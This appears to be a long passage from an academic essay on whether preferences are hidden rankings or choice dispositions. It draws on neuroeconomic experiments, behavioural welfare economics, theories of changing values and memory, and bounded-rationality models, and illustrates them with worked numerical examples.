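They tested this with two monkeys in 97 sessions, using a current of 50 microamps. As predicted, the monkeys' choices tended to shift towards the juice with the larger range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was modest, about 0.34, but it appeared in both animals. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers changed the ranges but kept the same juices and electrode position, and the shift typically changed in the predicted direction. This makes it hard to attribute the effect to a particular juice or spot in the brain.

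In another experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamps during either offer made them favour the other one. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two, also made their choices more variable. Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the strong current had disrupted both the calculation and the comparison of values. But in a follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), they cautioned that such a strong current might also affect nerve fibres. If those fibres only pass through the area, the disrupted comparison could take place elsewhere.

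The experiment with the weaker current is the better evidence, because the researchers could predict which way the choices would shift. It identifies a cause of choice, a signal tied to a particular juice and its amount. Calling this signal a preference requires the further assumption that whatever plays this role in a choice is what the animal prefers. The result also does not show that the animal has a fixed ranking. An extra spike corresponds to more value when the range of values on offer is larger, and the prediction depends on this. It would fail if each firing rate always corresponded to the same value.

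### Conflicting results in rats and mice

Researchers have also switched off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents, with conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) inactivated the medial part in rats and found that the rats chose as before. An earlier study by the group had found the same for the lateral part. Inactivating the medial part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more work than the last, so the inactivation was effective.

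By contrast, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that inactivating a lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice changed the relative values of juices erratically and made choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region, the dorsomedial striatum, to make economic choices.

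The conflict may arise because the area does something more general than valuing options. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) argue that animals don't need it for simple choices between rewards whose value they have already experienced. They describe an emerging view that the area represents the structure of a task, which helps an animal predict outcomes and their value. If so, damage to the area could disrupt choices in an unfamiliar task without destroying any store of preferences.

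Inactivation experiments can show that an animal needs a brain area to choose consistently. To infer that the area stores the animal's preferences, we would have to rule out that it supplies something else the choice depends on, such as a memory of which picture goes with which juice.

### Value measured by preference

Hayden and Niv argue that even perfect recordings might not identify value. Suppose the firing of some neurons exactly matches the values we infer from an animal's choices. To show that the neurons encode value and not merely preference, we would need to find a case in which value and preference differ and see which one the firing matches. But we used the animal's preferences to measure its values. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because we have no outside reference point for checking our estimates of value.

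In one of two tests that Hayden and Niv propose, a monkey sees a new combination of two pictures, each of which signals 0.1 ml of juice. If the neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had run this test. That result would rule out the possibility that the neurons only recognise particular pictures, but neurons that added up volumes of juice would produce it too. Combining different rewards, such as juice and food, would be a harder test of whether the neurons encode value on a common scale.

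Hayden and Niv's other test uses experiments in which people come to prefer an item because researchers drew attention to it or showed it repeatedly. They say a signal of the item's value should stay the same, since the item is no better than before. But according to studies they cite, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes with the preference.

This counts against the idea that the area tracks a value that stays constant while preferences change. But a defender of value neurons could say that the training made people value the item more. Asking whether the training changed their values or only their choices is like asking whether the Lanzhou noodles change the diner's preferences. We have to decide what counts as a value before we can use the recordings to answer that question.

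### Learning what to choose without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv suggest that much of the time the brain may learn a policy directly, as a set of tendencies to choose one option over another, without calculating values. In their example, four options yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that strengthens whichever choices turn out better than expected may end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses as well as possible, but one can't tell from its tendencies that the second option is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

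This model can make different predictions from one with stored values. Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned to choose within a pair of options that sometimes won money and within a pair that sometimes lost it. Suppose the options in the first pair win €1 with probabilities of 75% and 25%, and those in the second pair lose €1 with probabilities of 25% and 75%. The worse winning option is worth 25 cents on average, and the better losing option −25 cents. Yet when people chose between these two kinds of option, they tended to pick the better losing one. They might do this if they had learned only which option to favour within each pair, but not if they had learned the average payment from each option.

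The result is good evidence that people sometimes learn how options compare without learning their value on a common scale. It fits the dispositional reading if we also assume that these learned tendencies are people's preferences. But everyone in the experiment presumably wanted to win money and not lose it, so it is more natural to say that they chose against their preferences because they had learned the wrong thing. A policy also seems less likely to explain choices between many different amounts of juice, as in Ballesta and colleagues' experiments, because the monkey would need suitable tendencies for many combinations.

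Hayden and Niv think that policies could explain decoy effects, since the probabilities of choosing the options must add up to one. They acknowledge that models with values can also explain these effects if the values adjust to the range on offer.

### Imprecise values

On another view, the brain does have values on a single scale but represents them imprecisely. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that greater precision uses more energy, and that evolution may have struck an efficient balance between saving energy and choosing consistently. One of his examples is a person who prefers a 50% chance of $10 to a sure $3, but switches to the sure $3 when a 50% chance of $3 is added as a decoy for it.

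Glimcher attributes many inconsistencies to divisive normalization, in which the response to each option shrinks as the total value on offer grows. In a simple version, the response to an option is its value divided by one plus the sum of all the values. If eggplant is worth 10 and Xi'an noodles 9, the responses are 10/20 = 0.50 and 9/20 = 0.45. Adding Lanzhou noodles worth 6 reduces them to 10/26 = 0.38 and 9/26 = 0.35. The difference between these two responses shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.04, so the same amount of random noise will cause more mistakes.

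But eggplant still has the higher value, because dividing both values by the same number can't change their order. This version explains why a longer menu makes the diner less consistent, but not why she starts choosing Xi'an noodles more often than eggplant. To explain that, we would need a version that affects the two dishes differently, for example by adjusting separately for each of their features.

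### Where in a decision do errors arise?

Glimcher attributes the noise to how the brain represents values, but a person can also misperceive her options, combine information badly or pick something other than what she decided on. Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues tried to separate such errors in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016). People saw a sequence of tilted striped patterns and judged which of several sources had produced it. Each source tended to produce patterns tilted in a particular direction, but their tilts overlapped, so one pattern was weak evidence and people had to combine several.

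Selecting the final response adds noise once per decision, while seeing the patterns and combining them add noise with every pattern. Suppose each pattern adds noise with a variance of 1, and the final selection adds noise with a variance of 4. The total is 8 after four patterns and 20 after sixteen, so we can calculate the noise per pattern from the increase. To separate seeing from combining, the researchers compared choices between two possible sources with choices among three. The extra source makes the inference more complicated but doesn't make the patterns harder to see.

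They found that imperfect inference caused most of the errors, and that seeing and response selection contributed less. They also divided the inference errors into random and systematic ones. Only random errors can make a person answer differently when the same sequence appears twice. About two-thirds of the accuracy lost to inference came from random errors, and the rest from systematic departures from the best way of combining the evidence.

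This locates a source of noise more exactly than the diner's orders could, and it fits models in which an agent calculates imprecisely. But the researchers knew the correct way to combine the patterns because they had designed the sources. We have no known correct answer for the diner, so we could measure how much her orders vary, but we couldn't say which ones are errors.

We can treat all the variation in her choices as error only if we assume the structural reading. We could find that the variation arises when she combines her impressions of the dishes and still not know whether her preference comes before that step or includes it.

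### Lotteries without the risk

A lottery with a 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average. Many people value it at more than that, and value a 90% chance of $25 at less than its average of $22.50. A standard explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether people would show the same pattern when there was no risk and their valuations could be checked against a correct answer.

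He described a lottery as a set of boxes containing money, one of which would be opened at random. He then used the same boxes to describe a riskless payment, which he called a mirror. If ten boxes out of a hundred contain $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror always pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50. Someone who wants more money should value the mirror at exactly $2.50, whatever she thinks about risk, though she has to do some arithmetic to see this.

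Oprea found that people overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and often by as much. He also found apparent loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, in riskless tasks where nobody could lose money. People who showed these patterns more strongly for mirrors also tended to show them more strongly for lotteries. He concluded that much of what economists attribute to people's attitudes to risk comes from mistakes in evaluating complicated options.

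If he is right, he has found a cause of choice that researchers had mistaken for a preference. His argument from mirrors to lotteries assumes that people want more money, which is hard to dispute, and that the same process produces both valuations. The correlation between the valuations supports the second assumption but does not prove it.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues challenge the second premise in a comment (2025). They point out that about 75% of Oprea's participants made mistakes on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Someone who thinks a mirror is a lottery will value it like one. They report that valuations of lotteries and mirrors were less similar among participants who made no mistakes on those questions.

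Careless answers could also produce the pattern. Suppose 80% of people value every option at its average payment, and the other 20% choose amounts between $0 and $25 at random, which average $12.50. The group's mean valuation is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50 for the option worth $2.50, and $20.50 for the option worth $22.50. The group seems to overvalue the first and undervalue the second, although nobody gives any probability the wrong weight. The median valuations would be much closer to the correct amounts.

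This is a strong objection to using the mirrors to measure how hard the arithmetic is. But excluding everyone who made a mistake creates another problem, because the people who misunderstand instructions are probably also those who find complicated options hardest. If Oprea is right about complexity, its effects should be largest in these people. A better test would make sure everyone understood that a mirror carries no risk, then vary only how hard its value is to calculate.

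Even a perfect version of the experiment would be hard to adapt to the restaurant. A mirror works because we can tell what it is worth to someone by counting the money. To test in the same way whether the diner makes a mistake when she orders Xi'an noodles, we would already need to know how much she values each dish.

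## The same question about welfare, changing values and memory

Economists who compare policies usually count a policy as better for someone if it gives her more of what she prefers. Thoma (2020) describes the liberal appeal of this standard as humility about other people's interests. But the standard requires each person to have one set of preferences, and many people choose differently when a seemingly irrelevant detail changes. On the structural reading, an economist could try to work out the diner's fixed ranking and use it to judge what is better for her. On the dispositional reading, she has only tendencies to choose, which favour eggplant on one menu and noodles on another.

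When two choices are inconsistent, it is often unclear which one is wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues gave some students a coffee mug and offered to buy it back at various prices. Other students chose between receiving a mug and money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the sellers' median valuation was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

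### Subtracting the mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe the mistakes as decisions people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

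Sometimes we can identify the mistake easily. Energy companies often sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers have made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. We can rank the tariffs by price without relying on anyone's judgement, but we have no comparable way to rank a mug against $5.

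In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a method for harder cases. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. If the patient's answers were inconsistent, the doctor fits a model in which the patient gives some probabilities too much weight and others too little. The doctor then keeps the patient's utilities but replaces the distorted weights with the real probabilities.

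We can try this on a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Gamble 3 offers an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. This violates expected utility theory, because the first pair is just the second pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 added to each gamble.

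Suppose that $500,000 has a utility of 1 for a patient and $2,500,000 has a utility of 1.3. Suppose also that she treats chances of 10%, 11% and 99% as if they were 0.186, 0.195 and 0.912. In Gamble 2, the larger prize gets a weight of 0.186 and the smaller one gets 0.912 − 0.186 = 0.726.

| Gamble | Value with her weights | Value with the real probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
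| 3 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Her weights produce the usual pair of choices. After the correction, she prefers Gamble 2 to Gamble 1, so a doctor using this method would overrule her choice of the sure prize.

Leonard Savage made the same pair of choices when he first saw the problem, but he removed the inconsistency in the opposite way. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of winning $2,500,000, and found that he wouldn't. So he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and changed his mind about Gambles 3 and 4. Both corrections make the preferences consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to favour either.

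Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the doctor is supposed to have corrected. People answering Allais's questions know the probabilities, because the questions state them. The distorted weights would be errors if people were trying to calculate expected utilities and put in the wrong numbers, but few people reason like that. Expected utility theory may roughly predict their choices without describing how they think.

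### A rational agent in a faulty shell

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information, calculates badly and fails to carry out its decisions. Economists use psychology to explain the shell's faults, but assume the inner agent is rational without explaining why. Kahneman had already objected in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

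This is close to the structural reading, except that the preferences are in a different place. Aronowitz's small agent makes the decisions but can't see the ranking behind the barrier, whereas the inner rational agent knows its ranking but has trouble getting the rest of the person to act on it.

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues object to identifying the inner agent with the slow kind. They argue that deliberate thinking evolved later, as an addition to processes that could already guide action. It may help with difficult problems without being able to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

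Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who goes to a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imaginary man, SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner would know everything about what cake does to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if these facts and his own values don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error by taking the one that attracts him at that moment, so the display could still influence him.

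If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues point out that we might have no way to discover which ranking he would invent, and that it would hardly be a preference Joe already has.

This is a convincing argument against assuming that everyone has a complete set of hidden preferences. It is less damaging to the structural reading of the diner, because her model includes a ranking that she would approach by taking more samples, and she doesn't need perfect reasoning to have it. But the argument raises the question of whether real people resemble the model. If Joe kept favouring whatever was at the front, however long he thought at the counter, he would arrive at one ranking on Monday and the opposite one on Tuesday. Comparing two labellings of the diner's model can't settle whether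 Joe has such a ranking, but observing him for longer might.

### Hausman's defence

Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. In their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues report his example of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do. He also treats preferences as evidence about welfare, and doesn't think welfare consists in satisfying them.

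Infante and colleagues respond by adding to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also cares about small pleasures and thinks people can follow their resolutions too slavishly. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having brought only enough money for fruit. We could ask him which attitude represents his true self, but his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked.

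The two Joes are different men, and Hausman seems to be right about his. If Joe regrets the cake in every setting where we ask him, and never regrets the fruit, we have good evidence that he would be better off with fruit. We don't need to suppose that anyone inside him has already done the reasoning. If Joe sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes the fruit, Infante and colleagues are right that we would be choosing which regret to count. Researchers could find out which kind of Joe is more common by asking people about their regrets in several settings. They would still have to assume that a steady regret is better evidence of someone's good than his repeated choices are.

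Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that we often can't say which method is unbiased. For example, people may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the large one when they value each separately. Choosing and pricing both look like fair ways to find out what someone prefers.

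The same difficulty arises in a simple model of attention. Suppose Joe scores an apple 8 for health and 4 for pleasure, and a cake 2 for health and 9 for pleasure. He multiplies each score by the attention he gives to that feature, and the display changes his attention.

| Situation | Weight on health | Weight on pleasure | Apple | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple at the front | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
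| Cake at the front | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Equal attention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Even equal attention, which may look unbiased, favours different foods depending on how we divide the features. With the original two features, it favours the apple. If we divide pleasure into taste and comfort, and each food scores the same on both as it did on pleasure, equal attention to all three features gives the apple (8 + 4 + 4)/3 = 5.3 and the cake (2 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6.7. Infante and colleagues argue that calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation of Joe's choices. They are right, and the case is very similar to the diner's, because the label changes no prediction but determines which choice we call a mistake.

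### Judging welfare from choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid these problems by leaving hidden preferences out. Roughly, they count x as better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available. They show that under weak assumptions this relation never forms a cycle in which x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. It also ranks as many options as any standard can without overruling people's choices.

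In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim prefers this approach because he thinks the alternatives face serious conceptual difficulties. Inferring well-being from choices may require unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. He also doubts that economists can measure well-being directly.

Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale sandwich, which Joe never takes when he could have cake or fruit. Bernheim and Rangel can then say that replacing the fruit with sandwiches would be bad for him. They can't rank cake against fruit, because he sometimes chooses each when the other is available. Likewise, if the diner always orders eggplant from the short menu and Xi'an noodles from the long one, Bernheim and Rangel can rank both dishes above Lanzhou noodles but not against each other. If she draws samples and occasionally orders almost anything, they can rank very little, because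 they rank one dish above another only if she never orders the second when the first is available.

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to set aside choices that people made when they couldn't attend to information or process it properly. If Joe took the cake because he didn't notice the fruit at the back, we could ignore that choice and conclude that fruit is better for him. But he may also overlook the cake when the fruit is at the front. Discarding both choices leaves us with no evidence, and discarding only one requires a reason that we can't get from his choices.

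The planner must also decide what counts as the same option. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that decision theory doesn't tell us how to do this. If cake at the front is a different option from cake at the back, Joe hasn't reversed any preference. Bernheim and Rangel instead treat the cake's position as part of the circumstances, which seems sensible for a cafeteria but is still a judgement about what matters to Joe.

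Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argue against Bernheim and Rangel that economists should model the mental process that produces choices. According to Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, Manzini and Mariotti would also let economists use surveys and brain recordings to decide between models. Such evidence could show that Joe had overlooked the fruit. Even with the right model, a planner would still need to know which part of it represents Joe's good.

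### What should the cafeteria do?

Thaler and Sunstein use the cafeteria to argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. The director has to put something at the front, and whatever she puts there will sell better. They accept that customers this easily swayed lack the well-formed preferences economists usually assume, but they still want her to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment. What she should do about Joe depends on which view she adopts.

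| View | Which does Joe prefer? | Advice to the director |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein | Whichever he would choose without limits of attention, information, reasoning or self-control | Put that food at the front |
| Hausman | Fruit, if his concern for his health and his regrets support this | Count fruit as better for him, but be wary of steering him by its position |
| Bernheim and Rangel | His choices don't tell us | Don't replace either with stale sandwiches; the choices give no reason to prefer one display |
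| Infante and colleagues | Perhaps neither | Don't claim that a display serves his true preferences; respect what he chooses |

Hausman's caution comes from a 2010 article he wrote with Brynn Welch. They thought using people's psychological weaknesses to guide them reduces their control over their choices, even when it benefits them. Rational persuasion doesn't have this drawback, so the director could put up a sign about sugar.

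Infante and colleagues think economists might do better to advise citizens than to advise benevolent planners. People who know that their choices vary with the situation may still want officials to respect those choices. Robert Sugden has developed a standard of this kind, based on people's opportunities to choose rather than the preferences behind their choices. It gives the director a reason to sell both foods but leaves open which should go at the front.

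They also offer planners a more modest way to keep using consistent preferences. An economist studying where unemployed people live may have to assign someone with two homes to one address. She does this to make the data fit her model, without claiming to know where he really lives. A planner could likewise assign Joe a preference for fruit because her model requires him to have some preference. This may be good enough for running a cafeteria, but it wouldn't help a psychologist who wants to say whether Joe is rational, because she would be evaluating a preference she had assigned him for convenience.

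Purification could also go wrong with the diner, even if she has a hidden ranking. In Howes and colleagues' model, a decoy gives useful information as long as nobody has planted it to influence her. If the Lanzhou noodles are such a decoy, a planner who treats them as a distraction and relies only on her orders from the short menu would discard the better evidence of what she likes. To know which orders to discard, the planner must already know whether the extra dish informs or misleads her.

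### Values that change over a lifetime

Most people come to want different things as they get older. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how we should make decisions that will affect us after our values have changed, especially when the decision itself may change them. Aronowitz thinks this question also raises the individuation problem.

Suppose Nora is choosing between teaching and trading shares. She now values a life as a teacher at 7 and a life as a trader at 4. She expects that ten years of trading would lead her to value a trader's life at 9 and a teacher's at 3, while ten years of teaching would leave her values unchanged. By her present values, she should teach. But after ten years, she would value her life at 9 as a trader and at 7 as a teacher.

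One answer is that Nora has a single true utility function, which she gradually discovers. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution, and Aronowitz compares it to the structural reading, because Nora's real values stay the same but are partly hidden from her. If Nora has a credence of ½ that the trader's values are the true ones and ½ that her present values are, the expected utility of teaching is ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5, and that of trading is ½ × 4 + ½ × 9 = 6.5. She should become a trader whenever her credence in the trader's values is above ⅓.

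Another answer, the Unchanging Utility Solution, is that her basic values never change but lead her to want different things in different circumstances. Perhaps Nora has always wanted absorbing work, and ten years of practice would make trading more absorbing for her than teaching. In that case she should become a trader, and she can want this without discovering anything about her values. Aronowitz treats this as one form of the dispositional reading, on which Nora has the same dispositions throughout her life and they produce different behaviour in different contexts. In another form, her dispositions depend so much on context that we should say she has different values at different times.

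Pettigrew accepts neither solution. It is hard to believe that every change of values is a discovery, since flattery, grief or a blow to the head can also change a person's values. There also doesn't have to be one correct way to value teaching and trading. The idea of unchanging values works well for tastes. A child who loves sweets may grow into an adult who loves olives, but both want food they enjoy. The idea works less well for someone who once valued honesty for its own sake and no longer does. We could say that she always wanted to live in a way she found satisfying, but this leaves out that she used to care about honesty whether or not it satisfied her.

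The idea that people discover their values faces another problem when they can predict how those values will change. If Nora is sure that ten years of evidence will show that trading is worth 9, and she trusts that evidence, she should value it at 9 already. If she still values it at 4, either she hasn't accounted for what she expects to learn or she doesn't regard the change as learning. Discovering values therefore differs in substance from acquiring new ones, and we might detect the difference by asking whether she would defer to her older self.

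The comparison with the diner is therefore only partial. The structural and dispositional readings of the diner share one model, whereas Pettigrew's solutions can involve different accounts of what happens to Nora over ten years. Both solutions also include something that stays fixed, but they differ on whether the young Nora was ignorant of it.

Pettigrew proposes combining the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If Nora's present and later selves count equally, teaching scores (7 + 7)/2 = 7 and trading scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, so she should teach. She should trade only if her later self gets more than 60% of the weight. This avoids having to decide which self has her real values. But Nora needs some basis for choosing the weights, and the numbers must measure value on the same scale for a teacher and a trader.

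### Memories that are stored or constructed

Aronowitz finds a similar contrast in theories of memory. Samuel Gershman's rational analysis of memory (2021) treats remembering as a problem of encoding and decoding. An experience leaves a trace, and the person later has to work out what happened from the trace. Aronowitz calls this a structural interpretation because the trace exists whether or not the person ever recalls the event.

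On Donna Rose Addis and Daniel Schacter's theory, people construct memories of past episodes when they recall them. Aronowitz suggests that a dispositional interpretation could start from this idea. Between recalls, the person would have a tendency, like that of the Galton box, to construct one scene rather than another. But Addis and Schacter also think that people store details of past events and recombine them both to remember the past and to imagine the future.

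Aronowitz cautions that bringing the two theories under one formalism, as she did for the models of the diner, would take some work. Until someone does that, we can't assume the theories differ only in their labels. They might make different predictions, for example about when people will mix up details from separate events.

A much simpler model shows what a dispute about labels would look like. Suppose the diner's restaurant bills average €20 with a standard deviation of €6, and her memory trace of each bill has a random error with the same standard deviation. Her best estimate of a bill is then halfway between the trace and €20. If she paid €30 and her trace is €34, she will say she paid €27. Over many meals, the average squared error of her estimates is 18, compared with 36 for the traces alone.

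We could call the €34 her memory and the €27 a sensible guess based on it. She then often reports something other than what she remembers. Or, without changing any of her answers, we could call the €27 her memory, constructed from the €34 trace and her general knowledge of restaurants. She then reports her memories faithfully but remembers expensive meals as cheaper than they were.

Memory is easier to check than preference here, because we can look at the bill and see that her estimate was €3 too low without deciding which number was the memory. We have no such record of how much she likes eggplant. The labels may still matter if we want to know whether she is reporting her memory honestly, or whether she remembered something before a friend reminded her of it.

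### Access tables

A reminder can let someone use information they couldn't use a moment earlier. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), argue that we therefore can't predict what people will do just by listing the information they have. We also need to know which information they can use for which purpose. Elga and Rayo set this out in an access table.

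Suppose Mira opens her office door every morning by typing 4719. When a colleague phones to ask for the code, she can remember only that it ends in 9, but if he suggests 4719, she recognises it at once.

| Purpose | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Opening the door | The code is 4719 |
| Answering "What is the code?" | The code ends in 9 |
| Answering "Is it 4719?" | The code is 4719 |

The table correctly predicts that Mira can get into her office but can't tell her colleague the code. If we said simply that she knows the code, or that she doesn't, we would get one of these predictions wrong. The table can also describe the people who misjudged how common "-ing" words are, if each question gave them access to a different set of words.

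We can describe someone with an access table without choosing between the structural and dispositional readings. A structural theorist can say that Mira believes the code is 4719 but can't always reach that belief, while a dispositional theorist can say that her belief consists in what she is disposed to do in each situation, and they can still agree on every row. We could predict the diner's orders with a similar table, listing eggplant for the short menu and Xi'an noodles for the long one, without deciding which row shows her real preference.

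Whether the diner is rational again depends on whether the reading we adopt requires the rows of her table to agree. Each row is consistent by itself, so she breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if the rows have to agree. A table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. If we allow a new row for every menu, we explain no more than we would by calling each dish a new option whenever the menu changes.

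In *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022), Elga and Rayo represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. They also require the person to take account of obvious logical facts as her attention moves. She doesn't have to see every consequence of her beliefs, but she can use expected utility to decide what to think about next, and this will often give her reason to bring her separate credences together. Mira, for instance, could imagine standing at the door and notice which keys her fingers go to. Whether she should do so depends on how much her colleague needs the code and how long it would take her to work it out.

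## Norms made for limited agents

At the end of her paper, Aronowitz suggests where to look for a criterion of what counts as a preference. The missing constraints would partly be norms for agents with limits, concerning such things as efficiency, partial coherence and how an agent learns over time. She adds that philosophers may already have such norms without recognising what they are, but she doesn't develop one.

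Efficiency is a good place to start because it doesn't apply to an ideal agent, whose thinking takes no time, and because computer scientists have already defined it precisely.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) looked for a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. A chess program that worked through every line of play could always find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Having the program first decide which calculations are worth doing may not help, because that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

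Their solution is to compare whole programs. Let U measure how well things turn out, and let V be the average of U over the environments an agent might face, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent follows

f* = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f,

where an agent function is any rule that leads from what the agent has perceived to what it does, **E** is the set of environments, and "argmax" picks out the f with the highest V. A bounded-optimal agent with machine M runs

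l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run.

A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it could hold any of roughly 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Only some of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. Nobody knows which, but the computer can run it.

In a smaller example of theirs, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes two seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the second takes five seconds for 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds for 0.7. If the deadline is known to be eight seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure has a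 50% chance, so its expected value is 0.25. Running all three, fastest first, also has an expected value of 0.25, and no other order does better.

Bounded optimality therefore constrains inner workings somewhat. Zynda's agent, who stores 6.4 and has to convert it before she bets, might miss a deadline that an agent with ordinary credences would meet. But two programs that produce the same actions at the same times are equally good by this standard, whatever we call their parts. Russell and Subramanian also treat U as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine, whose owners can decide what counts as success. The diner, however, has no designer, and we are trying to find out what she values.

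### How many samples are worth drawing?

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, seek to understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. The problem that *Resource-rational analysis* starts from is that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. Some researchers narrow the field with assumptions about what the mind can do, others with principles of rationality, and resource-rational analysis combines the two. We can write its basic idea as

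h* = argmax [E(u | h) − cost(h)], over all mental processes h that the person could use,

where E(u | h) is the expected utility of what she ends up doing and cost(h) is the expected cost of the time and effort.

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) apply this kind of reasoning to sampling. They discuss an experiment in which people predicted, for instance, the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best statistical prediction, but individual answers were spread out as if each person had thought of only a few cakes. Statisticians who estimate by sampling often want hundreds or thousands of samples, so Mozer and colleagues had objected that someone who uses two is doing something quite different from ideal statistical inference, rather than a rough version of it.

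Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples may be enough. Each additional sample improves a decision less than the last, and the time it takes could go to other decisions. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, making many quick, slightly worse decisions can earn more in the long run than making fewer, better ones.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each sample points to the right option with probability 0.7, and the agent goes with the majority. Each right choice earns the same reward, a wrong one earns nothing, and the agent always has another choice to make. One unit of time is the time it takes to draw a sample. If acting on a choice takes 10 units, a choice based on three samples takes 13 in total.

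| Samples | Right choices | Right choices per 1,000 units if acting takes 10 | If acting takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63.6 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 60.3 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 55.8 | 15.2 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 51.4 | 15.3 |

If acting takes as long as 10 samples, taking one sample per choice gives the most right choices per unit of time. One remains the best number until acting takes about as long as 16 samples. If acting takes as long as 50, seven samples are best. Nine would make the agent right 90.1% of the time but give slightly fewer right choices per unit of time. The result depends on more choices waiting to be made, so it suits someone sorting parcels better than someone who eats out once a week.

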